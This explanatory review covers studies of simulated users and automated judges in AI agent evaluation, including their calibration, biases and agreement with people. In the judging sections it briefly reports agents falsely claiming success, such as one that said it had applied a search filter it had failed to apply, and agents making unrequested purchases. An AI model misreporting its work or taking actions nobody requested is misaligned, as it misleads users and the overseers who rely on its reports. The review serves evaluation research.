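*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The people were Americans recruited through Prolific. Three separate groups of them each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. Afterwards, the participants and simulators answered the same survey, which asked them to rate the agent on matters such as efficiency and whether they would use it again.

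The researchers compared the people and the simulators on four kinds of behaviour, using word lists and text patterns to measure how often each behaviour occurred. For a behaviour with rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the Dice score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

A score of 100 means the rates are equal. For example, GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of $2 \times 15.3/(49.0+15.3) \times 100$, or about 48. It wrote three words or fewer in 1.0% of its messages, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a score of about 7.

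The Dice score compares averages, so it can miss differences in how behaviour varies between users. If half of all customers were always polite and half never were, a simulator that was polite in every second message would score 100 even though no customer behaved that way.

To compare outcomes, the researchers sorted tasks into five levels of difficulty, based on the agent's average success with all the simulators. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success with a simulator and with people, weighted by the number of tasks at each level:

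$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{people}}(b)\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks at level $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with a simulator, but on 70% and 50% with people. Its overall success rate is 60% in both cases, but the ECE is 0.20.

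The User-Sim Index is the mean of six scores out of 100. Four are averages of Dice scores, one is 100 × (1 − ECE), and one measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. The table shows the scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash and for the three groups of people compared with each other.

| Component | What it compares | Gemini 2.0 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition, punctuation | 51.6 | 87.4 |
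| Information | How much detail customers give, and how early | 88.9 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging and certainty | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 76.9 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success at each level of difficulty | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Answers to the survey | 73.7 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Mean of the six | **74.7** | **92.7** |

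The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The 97.4 for people's ratings seems high, because it implies that different people gave almost identical ratings to different conversations. But even if it were 80, people's index would be 89.8, still far above any simulator's.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Scores tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's GPT models. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

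The index can mislead evaluators who need a simulator for only one purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as when groups of people were compared with each other, so it was one of the best simulators for estimating how often the agent would succeed. But it ranked 28th of 31 on the index because it didn't write or react like a customer, so Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the index's components separately.

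### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Simulated customers were generally more polite and cooperative than people, gave more information at the start and complained less. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode, then corrected an error and said they weren't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave its details in full sentences, confirmed the order number, asked for a refund through PayPal and finished in three turns.

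In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person refused the changes and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to go ahead with a different change. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the differences, so they don't show how common such exchanges were. The measure of reactions to errors is also imprecise, because it counts frustrated or accusatory words whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

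The researchers may also have underestimated the difference. They kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that participants had followed their instructions with reasonable effort. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. The screening may have removed some participants who were careless or impatient, as some real customers are.

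The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%. It was lower with the specialised simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to those simulators' difficulty in following the task instructions rather than to realistic behaviour.

An invented example shows how cooperative simulators could inflate success and even change which of two agents looks better:

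| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success when customers give every detail at once | 80% | 90% |
| Success when the agent has to ask for details | 65% | 50% |
| Overall, if 30% of customers give every detail at once | 69.5% | 62% |
| Overall, if 75% do | 76% | 80% |

If real customers give every detail 30% of the time and simulated ones 75%, both agents look better in simulation than they are. A developer relying on the simulation would also choose Agent Y, although Agent X serves real customers better. Zhou and colleagues did not run a test that changed only how much information simulators gave, so they can't say how much of the inflation this difference explains.

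Simulators also rated the agent more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined in detail, scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-level scale, but was slightly stricter in judging whether the task had succeeded.

People also often disagreed with the benchmark's check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what people care about. It can fail a valid solution, or pass an agent for correctly refusing a request. But some customers may have thought a task had succeeded because they hadn't noticed the agent's mistake.

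### Do simulators overestimate or underestimate agents?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the other study on τ-bench, found errors in both directions. Its participants were from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most of the groups compared. Each did four of 18 retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o.

The researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six success levels, from no successes to five. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate with the participants was 39.0%. The researchers conclude that simulation underestimates agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately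 difficult ones.

This is compatible with the inflation that Zhou and colleagues found. If a task's simulated success rate is 0%, the rate with people can only be the same or higher, so simulation can't overestimate the agent on that task. Some of these tasks may also have had a 0% rate by chance, since an agent that succeeds 20% of the time with a simulator will fail five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The result for moderate tasks is stronger evidence of a difference between simulators and people, because success with people could have been higher or lower than 60%.

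Overall, the success rate in this study was also higher with simulated users (50.0%) than with American participants (45.2%). The 50% results from choosing equal numbers of tasks at evenly spaced levels, so the gap of about five points applies only to this set of tasks.

The gap also varied between groups of customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who said they mostly spoke Standard American English, almost the same as with the simulator, but 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The ECE was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

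The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they recruited by race and dialect together, so they can't be sure that dialect caused the difference. Differences in success between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A developer who relied on the simulated average would not have learned that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

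The choice of simulator also changed the results. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two agents whose scores differ by a few points may therefore be equally good if their developers used different simulators.

Simulation can also point developers to the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulators, but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was more often responsible, for example because they misunderstood something or did only part of what the agent asked. An agent that checked for such misunderstandings might help real customers more than one that made fewer mistakes of its own.

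### Can better instructions fix a simulator?

Making a simulator more realistic in one way can make it less realistic in another. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the rate of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the share of messages containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, further from people's 1.7%. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

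When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulator's politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. The simulator's predictions improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but got worse for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerian participants. When the researchers instead gave the simulator a name and city from a particular country, its predictions improved for Indians, hardly changed for Nigerians and got worse for Kenyans.

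These experiments were small and don't show that prompting can't work. But researchers who adjust a simulator until it matches one group of people should test it on different people and tasks, or they may only be fitting it to that group.

### Simulated shoppers and real customers

A simulator for testing shopping agents would ideally reproduce a customer's preferences as well as their way of talking. Sun and colleagues tested this with 40 people who each did two tasks, such as finding a hiking jacket for under $200, using Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Rufus recommends products but leaves the choice to the customer. The participants had first answered a long survey about their background, personality and shopping habits, which the researchers used to create a "digital twin" of each person. Each twin, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then did the same tasks on Amazon.

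The twins and the people had conversations of similar length, averaging 2.1 and 1.9 turns. The researchers also report close agreement on whether to buy, but this is weak evidence because every person chose a product, so a twin that always bought something would have matched them perfectly.

The twins chose the same product as their human counterparts only 1.3% of the time. This is a strict test, since someone might pick a different monitor if they shopped again the next day. The study didn't ask people to repeat the tasks, so we don't know how much agreement was possible. Still, the twins are poor evidence of what a particular customer would buy.

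The twins also shopped differently from the people they simulated. The researchers counted the additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn each person's sequence of actions into their twin's, then scaled the result so that 1 meant identical sequences. The average was 0.11. Twins clicked on more of Rufus's recommendations than people did (1.9 versus 1.2), but people made about twice as many clicks in total.

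In the survey, people were more satisfied than their twins with the product they had chosen (4.5 versus 3.97 out of 5). Ratings of Rufus didn't differ significantly on most other measures, although with 40 people the study could have missed moderate differences. The paper is inconsistent about which group more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search.

The written comments differed more clearly. People complained that Rufus showed them clothes for the wrong gender and fewer products than a normal search. The twins rarely mentioned frustration and mostly praised Rufus for being efficient and well organised. A company that tested only with twins would have missed most of these complaints.

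The twins also had only the information that the survey had collected. A digital twin of the traveller to Porto might include the fact that she is careful with money, but unless the survey had asked about her sleep, the twin would have no basis for rejecting a room above a bar.

### Simulated partners in joint work

A customer mostly has to answer the agent's questions, but someone working alongside an agent also has to decide when to speak up. *Collaborative Gym*, an evaluation framework from 2024, let people and agents work in a shared environment without taking turns. HAS-Bench, a newer benchmark, uses some of *Collaborative Gym*'s measures, including how evenly the two sides share the initiative.

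*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 397 tasks from earlier benchmarks in retail, telecoms, air travel, coding, research and bargaining. By default, GPT-4.1 plays the human partner, who can answer questions, comment on the agent's work and approve or refuse actions. Across five agents, working with this partner as an equal raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points compared with working alone.

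Wu and colleagues had people check a sample of the scenarios for realism, natural interaction and correct scoring. These checks help to establish that the tasks are sensible, but not that GPT-4.1 behaves as a person would in them. The researchers also ran some tasks with three other models as the partner. This can show whether the results depend on the simulator, but several simulators could agree and still differ from people.

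On the benchmark, changing only the simulated partner's personality shifted the agent's success rate by 63 percentage points in bargaining. The shift was 22 points in coding and less than 7 in the three customer-service domains. Bargaining results are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would perform with real people unless the simulated personalities resemble theirs.

In one test, the simulated partner volunteered useful information at a fixed point instead of waiting for the agent to ask. The agent then completed 27 coding and research tasks that it had failed with the ordinary partner, but failed 13 that it had completed before. The researchers attribute these 13 failures to information that came too early or distracted the agent. The test shows that timing affects an agent's work, but it can't show when real users would step in, because the researchers set the timing themselves.

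### What simulation can test

Simulated users are useful for finding faults that don't depend on realistic human behaviour. If an agent gives refunds that its policy forbids, or crashes when a customer changes an order twice, a simulator can expose the problem before any person encounters it. Simulators can also run the same tests on every new version and cover situations that would be rare in a small human study.

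Researchers can use both simulated users and people to compare agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for a broad comparison, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. If the agents rank in the same order with people, the simulated results are more credible. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several models as simulators and, where possible, checking the results against people from varied backgrounds.

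Neither method of checking success rates would show whether a simulator notices an agent's mistakes as often as people do. In HAS-Bench, an agent passes the authorisation test if it takes no protected action without approval. A partner who approved every request would produce the same perfect score as one who read each request carefully. The test measures whether the agent asks for approval, but oversight also depends on whether the user refuses when they should. A simulated partner may also lack the approval fatigue that real users may develop.

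A simulator may also overlook the same things as the agent, especially if both run on the same model. This is an inference, since none of the comparisons between people and simulators described here tested which planted errors each would catch. Suppose a hotel advertises free cancellation in large type but excludes certain dates further down the page. If the agent misses the exception, a simulated traveller running on the same model may miss it too and approve the payment. The developer would see a completed booking and a satisfied user, and if this happened every time, running more simulations would not reveal the error.

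HAS-Bench gives some reason to suspect that sharing a model matters. GPT-4.1 was the default partner and also judged much of the work, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were the agents that gained most from working with a partner. On research tasks, their success rates rose by 53 and 33 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing. But there are other possible explanations, such as that Claude often finished its research proposals without consulting the partner.

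A simulator can also be too good at oversight, because it has the user's requirements in writing and can check each one, whereas a busy person may forget some. Since it may also make the same mistakes as the agent, its detection rate could be higher or lower than people's. Using a different model for the simulator might reduce this overlap, but different models can share weaknesses. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, claims of popularity worked far more often on all six agents than on people, so a simulated shopper might approve purchases that most people would question.

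Researchers could test whether simulated users can stand in for people at spotting an agent's errors by planting known errors in recorded runs. They would show the runs to people, to simulators running on the agent's own model and to simulators running on other models. They would need to compare which errors each group missed as well as the detection and false-alarm rates, because people and simulators could each catch 40% of the errors without catching any of the same ones.

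## Do automated scores agree with the people who judge or use the agent?

Simulated users replace the person an agent works for. Evaluations can also replace the person who decides whether the agent succeeded with an automated judge, a language model that reads the agent's trajectory and gives a verdict. Developers use one when they can't write a fixed rule, such as a check of a shop's database, for every task.

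People can disagree with an automated score in two ways. Someone who examines the same run may reach a different verdict, or the score may be right about every run but a poor guide to users' experience. In the second case, an agent could gain ten points on a benchmark without becoming more useful to the people who work with it. Researchers have tested these possibilities separately, and an automated judge that agrees with human verdicts can still mislead developers about users' experience.

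### Why high agreement can mislead

The agreement rate is the share of runs on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Precision is the share of the runs passed by the judge that the person also passes. Recall is the share of the runs passed by the person that the judge also passes. Suppose a judge and a person each mark the same 100 hotel bookings:

| | Person: success | Person: failure | Total |
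|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Judge: failure | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agreement rate is 90% and precision is 88/96, or about 92%, but the judge caught only two of the ten failed bookings. A judge that passed every booking would also have agreed with the person 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

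$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person passed runs at their usual rates but independently of each other. In the table, $p_e$ is $0.90 \times 0.96 + 0.10 \times 0.04 = 0.868$, so $\kappa$ is $0.032/0.132$, or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that passed everything would score.

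Agreement also depends on how often the agent fails. If half the bookings had failed and the judge had been as accurate on successes and on failures as before, agreement would have dropped from 90% to 59%.

### What happened when people marked the runs

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged whether each run succeeded, based on the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and a third settled any disagreement. OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 in 56.3%, and the other four agents in 28% to 31%. One of those four was Browser Use, whose developers had reported a score near 90% on WebVoyager.

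WebVoyager's easier tasks explain part of the gap. A simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Lenient marking also contributes. WebVoyager's automated judge reads the agent's final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that it often passed failed runs because the answer contained false claims. Their study can't show how much each cause contributed, because they compared scores on different tasks and told the agents not to use Google.

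Marking every run by hand is slow, so WebJudge automates it. It lists the task's main requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, and then gives a verdict based on the most relevant screenshots and the agent's actions. It does not use the final answer. The table shows how often four automated judges agreed with people, averaged over the agents each could mark.

| Judge | Evidence it relies on | Using GPT-4o | Using o4-mini |
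|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | Includes the agent's written reasoning | 66.9% | Not tested |
| WebVoyager | Screenshots and final answer | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Autonomous Evaluation | Actions and last screenshot | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebJudge | Actions and selected screenshots | 83.6% | 85.7% |

Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots, and agreement fell sharply on longer runs for both WebVoyager's judge and Autonomous Evaluation. WebVoyager's judge had too many screenshots to process, while Autonomous Evaluation received only the last one and had no information about earlier steps. WebJudge's agreement stayed relatively high even for runs of 80 steps.

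The results for Operator also show that two versions of a judge with similar agreement rates can differ widely in how often they pass failed runs. WebJudge agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's runs when using GPT-4o and on 83.7% when using o4-mini. The published success rates imply that the GPT-4o version passed about 37% of the runs that people had failed, compared with about 17% for the o4-mini version.

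Even the better version was less accurate on individual runs than its overall score suggests. It gave Operator a success rate of 58.3%, close to the 61.3% people gave it, because its errors mostly cancelled out. It wrongly passed about 20 runs and wrongly failed about 29.

### Why rules undercount successes and language models overcount them

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts marked 1,302 runs by agents using four models on five benchmarks, including WebArena. The researchers then compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 automated judges and the benchmarks' own fixed rules on the same runs.

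The rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected nearly half of the runs that the experts had passed. The most precise of the 12 judges, which used GPT-4o and an outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

Scoring rules tend to reject valid work because their writers can't foresee every acceptable result. In one WebArena task, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the rule accepted only those three words.

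Automated judges tend to accept failed work because they rely on the agent's account of it. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the run as successful. Judges also overlook details. When a user asked an agent to buy cereal, the agent only added it to the basket, but the judge described the cereal as purchased.

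A short calculation shows how these errors affect a benchmark score. The number of runs that both the scorer and the experts pass equals precision times the number the scorer passes. It also equals recall times the number the experts pass. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{success rate reported by the scorer}}{\text{success rate according to experts}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

The success rate given by the rules is about two-thirds of the experts' rate ($55.9/83.8 \approx 0.67$), while the GPT-4o judge's is about 19% higher than the experts' rate ($83.1/69.8 \approx 1.19$).

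If every agent's score were wrong by the same proportion, developers could still use the scores to rank agents. On WebArena, the errors varied:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both automated methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. The percentages imply about 78 runs per agent, so the nine-point gap is only seven runs. All three methods agreed on the best and worst agents.

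LLM judges don't always overcount successes. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with o4-mini on these runs, its precision was 82%, but it was so strict that it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a WebArena success rate of only 33.3%. Rule-based scoring can also pass failed runs. Its precision was 83.8%, so about one in six of the runs it passed had failed according to the experts.

Judges were much worse at identifying side effects, such as an agent buying products nobody requested. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Side effects were rare, which makes high precision harder to achieve, but a developer who investigated every report would still spend most of the effort on false alarms.

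### Judging how the agent worked

An agent can work well and still fail, for example because a shop requires a login that the user hasn't provided. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore built a judge that assesses outcome and process separately. The outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the share of available points the agent earns for its work on each part of the task, with no penalty for obstacles it couldn't control.

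The Universal Verifier, an automated judge, writes its marking criteria before it is given the run, so that it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks separately for side effects.

The test used 246 runs by one web agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts marked 140 of these, and annotators hired through Browserbase marked the other 106. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between each judge and the human verdicts, and among the outside annotators.

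| Compared with human verdicts | Outcome, in-house | Outcome, outside | Process, in-house | Process, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Another annotator | – | 0.53–0.57 | – | 0.36–0.45 |

The Universal Verifier agreed with people less on process than on outcome, and the annotators also agreed with one another less on process. To judge process, the annotators had to decide how hard an agent should have tried and which obstacles excused it. The researchers also converted the process scores to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.8, so two annotators who gave 0.78 and 0.82 would count as disagreeing. The older automated judges show no consistent difference in agreement between process and outcome, but each gives only one verdict,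 which its designers never meant as a measure of process.

The outside annotators' runs show why kappa is useful. The published error rates imply that people passed only about 17% of these runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with people about 83% of the time, compared with 64% for WebJudge, but its kappa would have been 0.

WebJudge's 64% agreement is also far below the 85.7% in its original test. The two studies used different agents and marking guidelines, so agreement in one study may not hold in another. One possible reason for the drop is that WebJudge does not assess the final answer, so it would not detect when an agent found the right page but told the user something false.

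The Universal Verifier passed only 1% of failed runs in the in-house set and 8% in the outside set, but it rejected nearly a third of successful ones. On the in-house set, the error rates imply that people passed about 58% of runs and the verifier about 40%. This strictness helps developers keep failures out of training data, but it makes the verifier underestimate how often the agent succeeds. Rosset and colleagues refined the verifier by repeatedly testing it on the in-house set, so the outside set is the fairer test.

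A better model alone did not fix the older judges. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o in WebVoyager's judge, the share of failed in-house runs it passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful ones it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

Rosset and colleagues also used their verifier to re-mark runs on the WebVoyager benchmark. The success rate of an agent using GPT-5 fell from 90.6% to 71.0%, and Fara-7B's fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. Both sets of scores come from the same runs, so harder tasks can't explain the drop, as they might in the earlier comparison between WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. However, no people marked these runs, and the strict verifier may have rejected some real successes.

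### How much do human judges disagree?

Human verdicts are also imperfect. In a study by Lù and colleagues, two experts marked the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and agreed on 89.3% of them. Rosset and colleagues later examined 30 runs that the experts in that study had marked as successful, and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines.

Even careful judges can disagree in this way. Suppose a user asks for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent books the same table through OpenTable. One judge may pass the run because the agent booked the right table, while another may fail it for using the wrong site. Clearer guidelines can make judges more consistent, but they can't show which verdict the user would have preferred.

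Automated judges may also influence the people who check them. After the outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, and their kappa with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Its reasoning may have helped them find real errors they had missed. They may also have deferred to the verifier out of automation bias, so the higher kappa is weaker evidence that the verifier was right than independent agreement would be.

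### Do benchmark gains predict higher user ratings?

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* collected ratings from users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, rather than from judges marking work done for somebody else. About 15,000 people used the agent for their own work in more than 36,000 sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to a version of the agent, and users could rate each piece of work from one to five stars.

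Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, leaving 1,747 rated sessions from nearly 1,000 people. To make use of the rest, the researchers trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the session's code was pushed to a shared repository. The predictions were poor, with a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, so the researchers used them only to adjust the average of the real ones:

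$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the average real rating, and the two $\bar{f}$s are the average predicted ratings for unrated and rated sessions. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the predictions are more informative. Suppose real ratings average 4.0, and the model predicts an average of 3.9 for the rated sessions and 3.7 for the unrated ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is $4.0 + 0.5(3.7-3.9) = 3.9$.

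This made the confidence intervals about 40% narrower on average. The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. People who gave ratings sent more messages than those who didn't, so the assumption holds only roughly.

Overall, users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers sorted the sessions into seven kinds of work and compared the changes in users' ratings with those on a similar benchmark. The table shows the percentage change when the newer model replaced the older one.

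| Kind of work | Claude 3.7 to 4: ratings | Claude 3.7 to 4: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2 | +22.8 | +4.0 | +21.8 |
| Fixing failed automated builds and tests | +20.0 | −4.4 | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing problems in existing code | +15.7 | +12.4 | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | +14.1 | +9.7 | −6.1 | +15.8 |
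| Research | +11.6 | 0.0 | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1 | +2.3 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing programs from scratch | +0.6 | −5.5 | −17.9 | +19.0 |

GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred GPT-5 for only three kinds of work. Benchmark scores and user preferences differed most for writing programs from scratch. This might be because benchmarks usually give the agent complete instructions, while someone starting a new program may work out what they want as they go. The study did not test this explanation.

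The paper describes changes in benchmark scores and ratings as negatively correlated when GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4. It gives the correlation as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of figures in the table give about +0.30. With only seven pairs, the 95% interval for that value is roughly −0.6 to 0.9. The study therefore can't show whether benchmark gains generally predict higher ratings, although the two changes disagree widely in some individual pairs.

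Some of those disagreements may also be due to chance, since the researchers required only 35 ratings for a comparison. The prediction errors suggest that individual ratings vary by about 1.2 stars. With 35 ratings for each model, the difference between two models' average ratings would be uncertain by about 0.56 stars either way, or 14% of the average rating. Five of the seven changes in ratings for GPT-5 are smaller than that.

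### Can an agent finish the task and still be hard to work with?

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured task success and quality of collaboration separately. Agents did 101 command-line tasks without real users, once with full instructions and once with a scripted user who revealed requirements gradually, changed some of them and decided whether to authorise risky actions.

Across 11 models using the Claude Code harness, the average success rate was 47.4% with full instructions and 46.8% with the scripted user. Individual results changed much more, with interaction turning failure into success in 17.9% of runs and success into failure in 18.5%. Some of these results would have changed if the researchers had simply repeated the task.

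Agents with similar success rates could behave very differently towards the user. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 49.5% of the interactive tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.0%, but their collaboration scores were 17.1 and 43.4, respectively. These scores cover whether users can understand and redirect the agent, and whether it checks its work, is honest about risks, and respects limits on what it may do.

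Of the interactive runs that completed their task, 91.0% failed at least one applicable collaboration check. This figure may make the agents look worse at collaborating than they are, because the benchmark averages about 16 checklist items per task. If all 16 applied and were independent, an agent that passed each item 86% of the time would still fail at least one item in about 91% of runs.

The benchmark's joint score multiplies the task success rate by the collaboration score, so it can never exceed either one. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score of 8.5% in Codex is 50 points below its success rate with full instructions, but most of that gap comes from multiplying by its collaboration score of 0.171, not from completing fewer tasks.

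When agents forgot an earlier requirement, their finished work broke it in 91.3% of cases. Among the cases with faulty work where the benchmark also checked the agent's communication, the agent passed every communication check 53.3% of the time. In those cases, a user who judged the agent by what it wrote might have had no warning.

*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations for 115 hours as they worked on their own problems, mainly with Claude. They used 65.9% of the agent's 692 outputs unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Lawyers modified 41%, about twice the rate of any other group. The study did not measure how well the agent would have done alone, so it can't show whether automated success predicts good collaboration.

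Participants rated their collaboration with the agent four or five out of five in about 85% of sessions, and rated the quality of the output similarly. Nobody checked the outputs independently, so the ones participants adopted could still contain errors they hadn't noticed.

Hayati and colleagues then asked AI models to predict these ratings from the recordings. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a correlation of 0.38 for satisfaction, although the researchers tested it on fewer steps than the others. No other model exceeded 0.14. Guessing five out of five every time gave a smaller average error than any of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be almost no help in finding unhappy users, because it predicted an average satisfaction of 4.83 for steps that people had rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they had rated 5.

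### Are users right about how much an agent helps?

Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of benefit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. Its paper on the trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported that the developers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

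The result applies to early-2025 tools, but METR's later data suggest that AI saves time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) estimated that developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considered these later estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The trials are good evidence that people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, but not that current agents slow developers down by 19%.

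### What automated scores do well

Benchmarks can compare many agents under the same conditions, which is hard to do with real users. Liu and colleagues tested 33 combinations of model and harness on the same 101 tasks. In the OpenHands study, each comparison took two to three weeks, and GPT-5 came out too late to be included in the first, so the researchers had to run another.

Automated scores can also be consistent. When Xue and colleagues used the GPT-4o version of WebJudge to score the same runs three times, the agents' success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Consistent scores can still be biased, but WebJudge reliably separated the two strongest agents from the other four, as people had. Automated scores are less useful for choosing between agents a few points apart.

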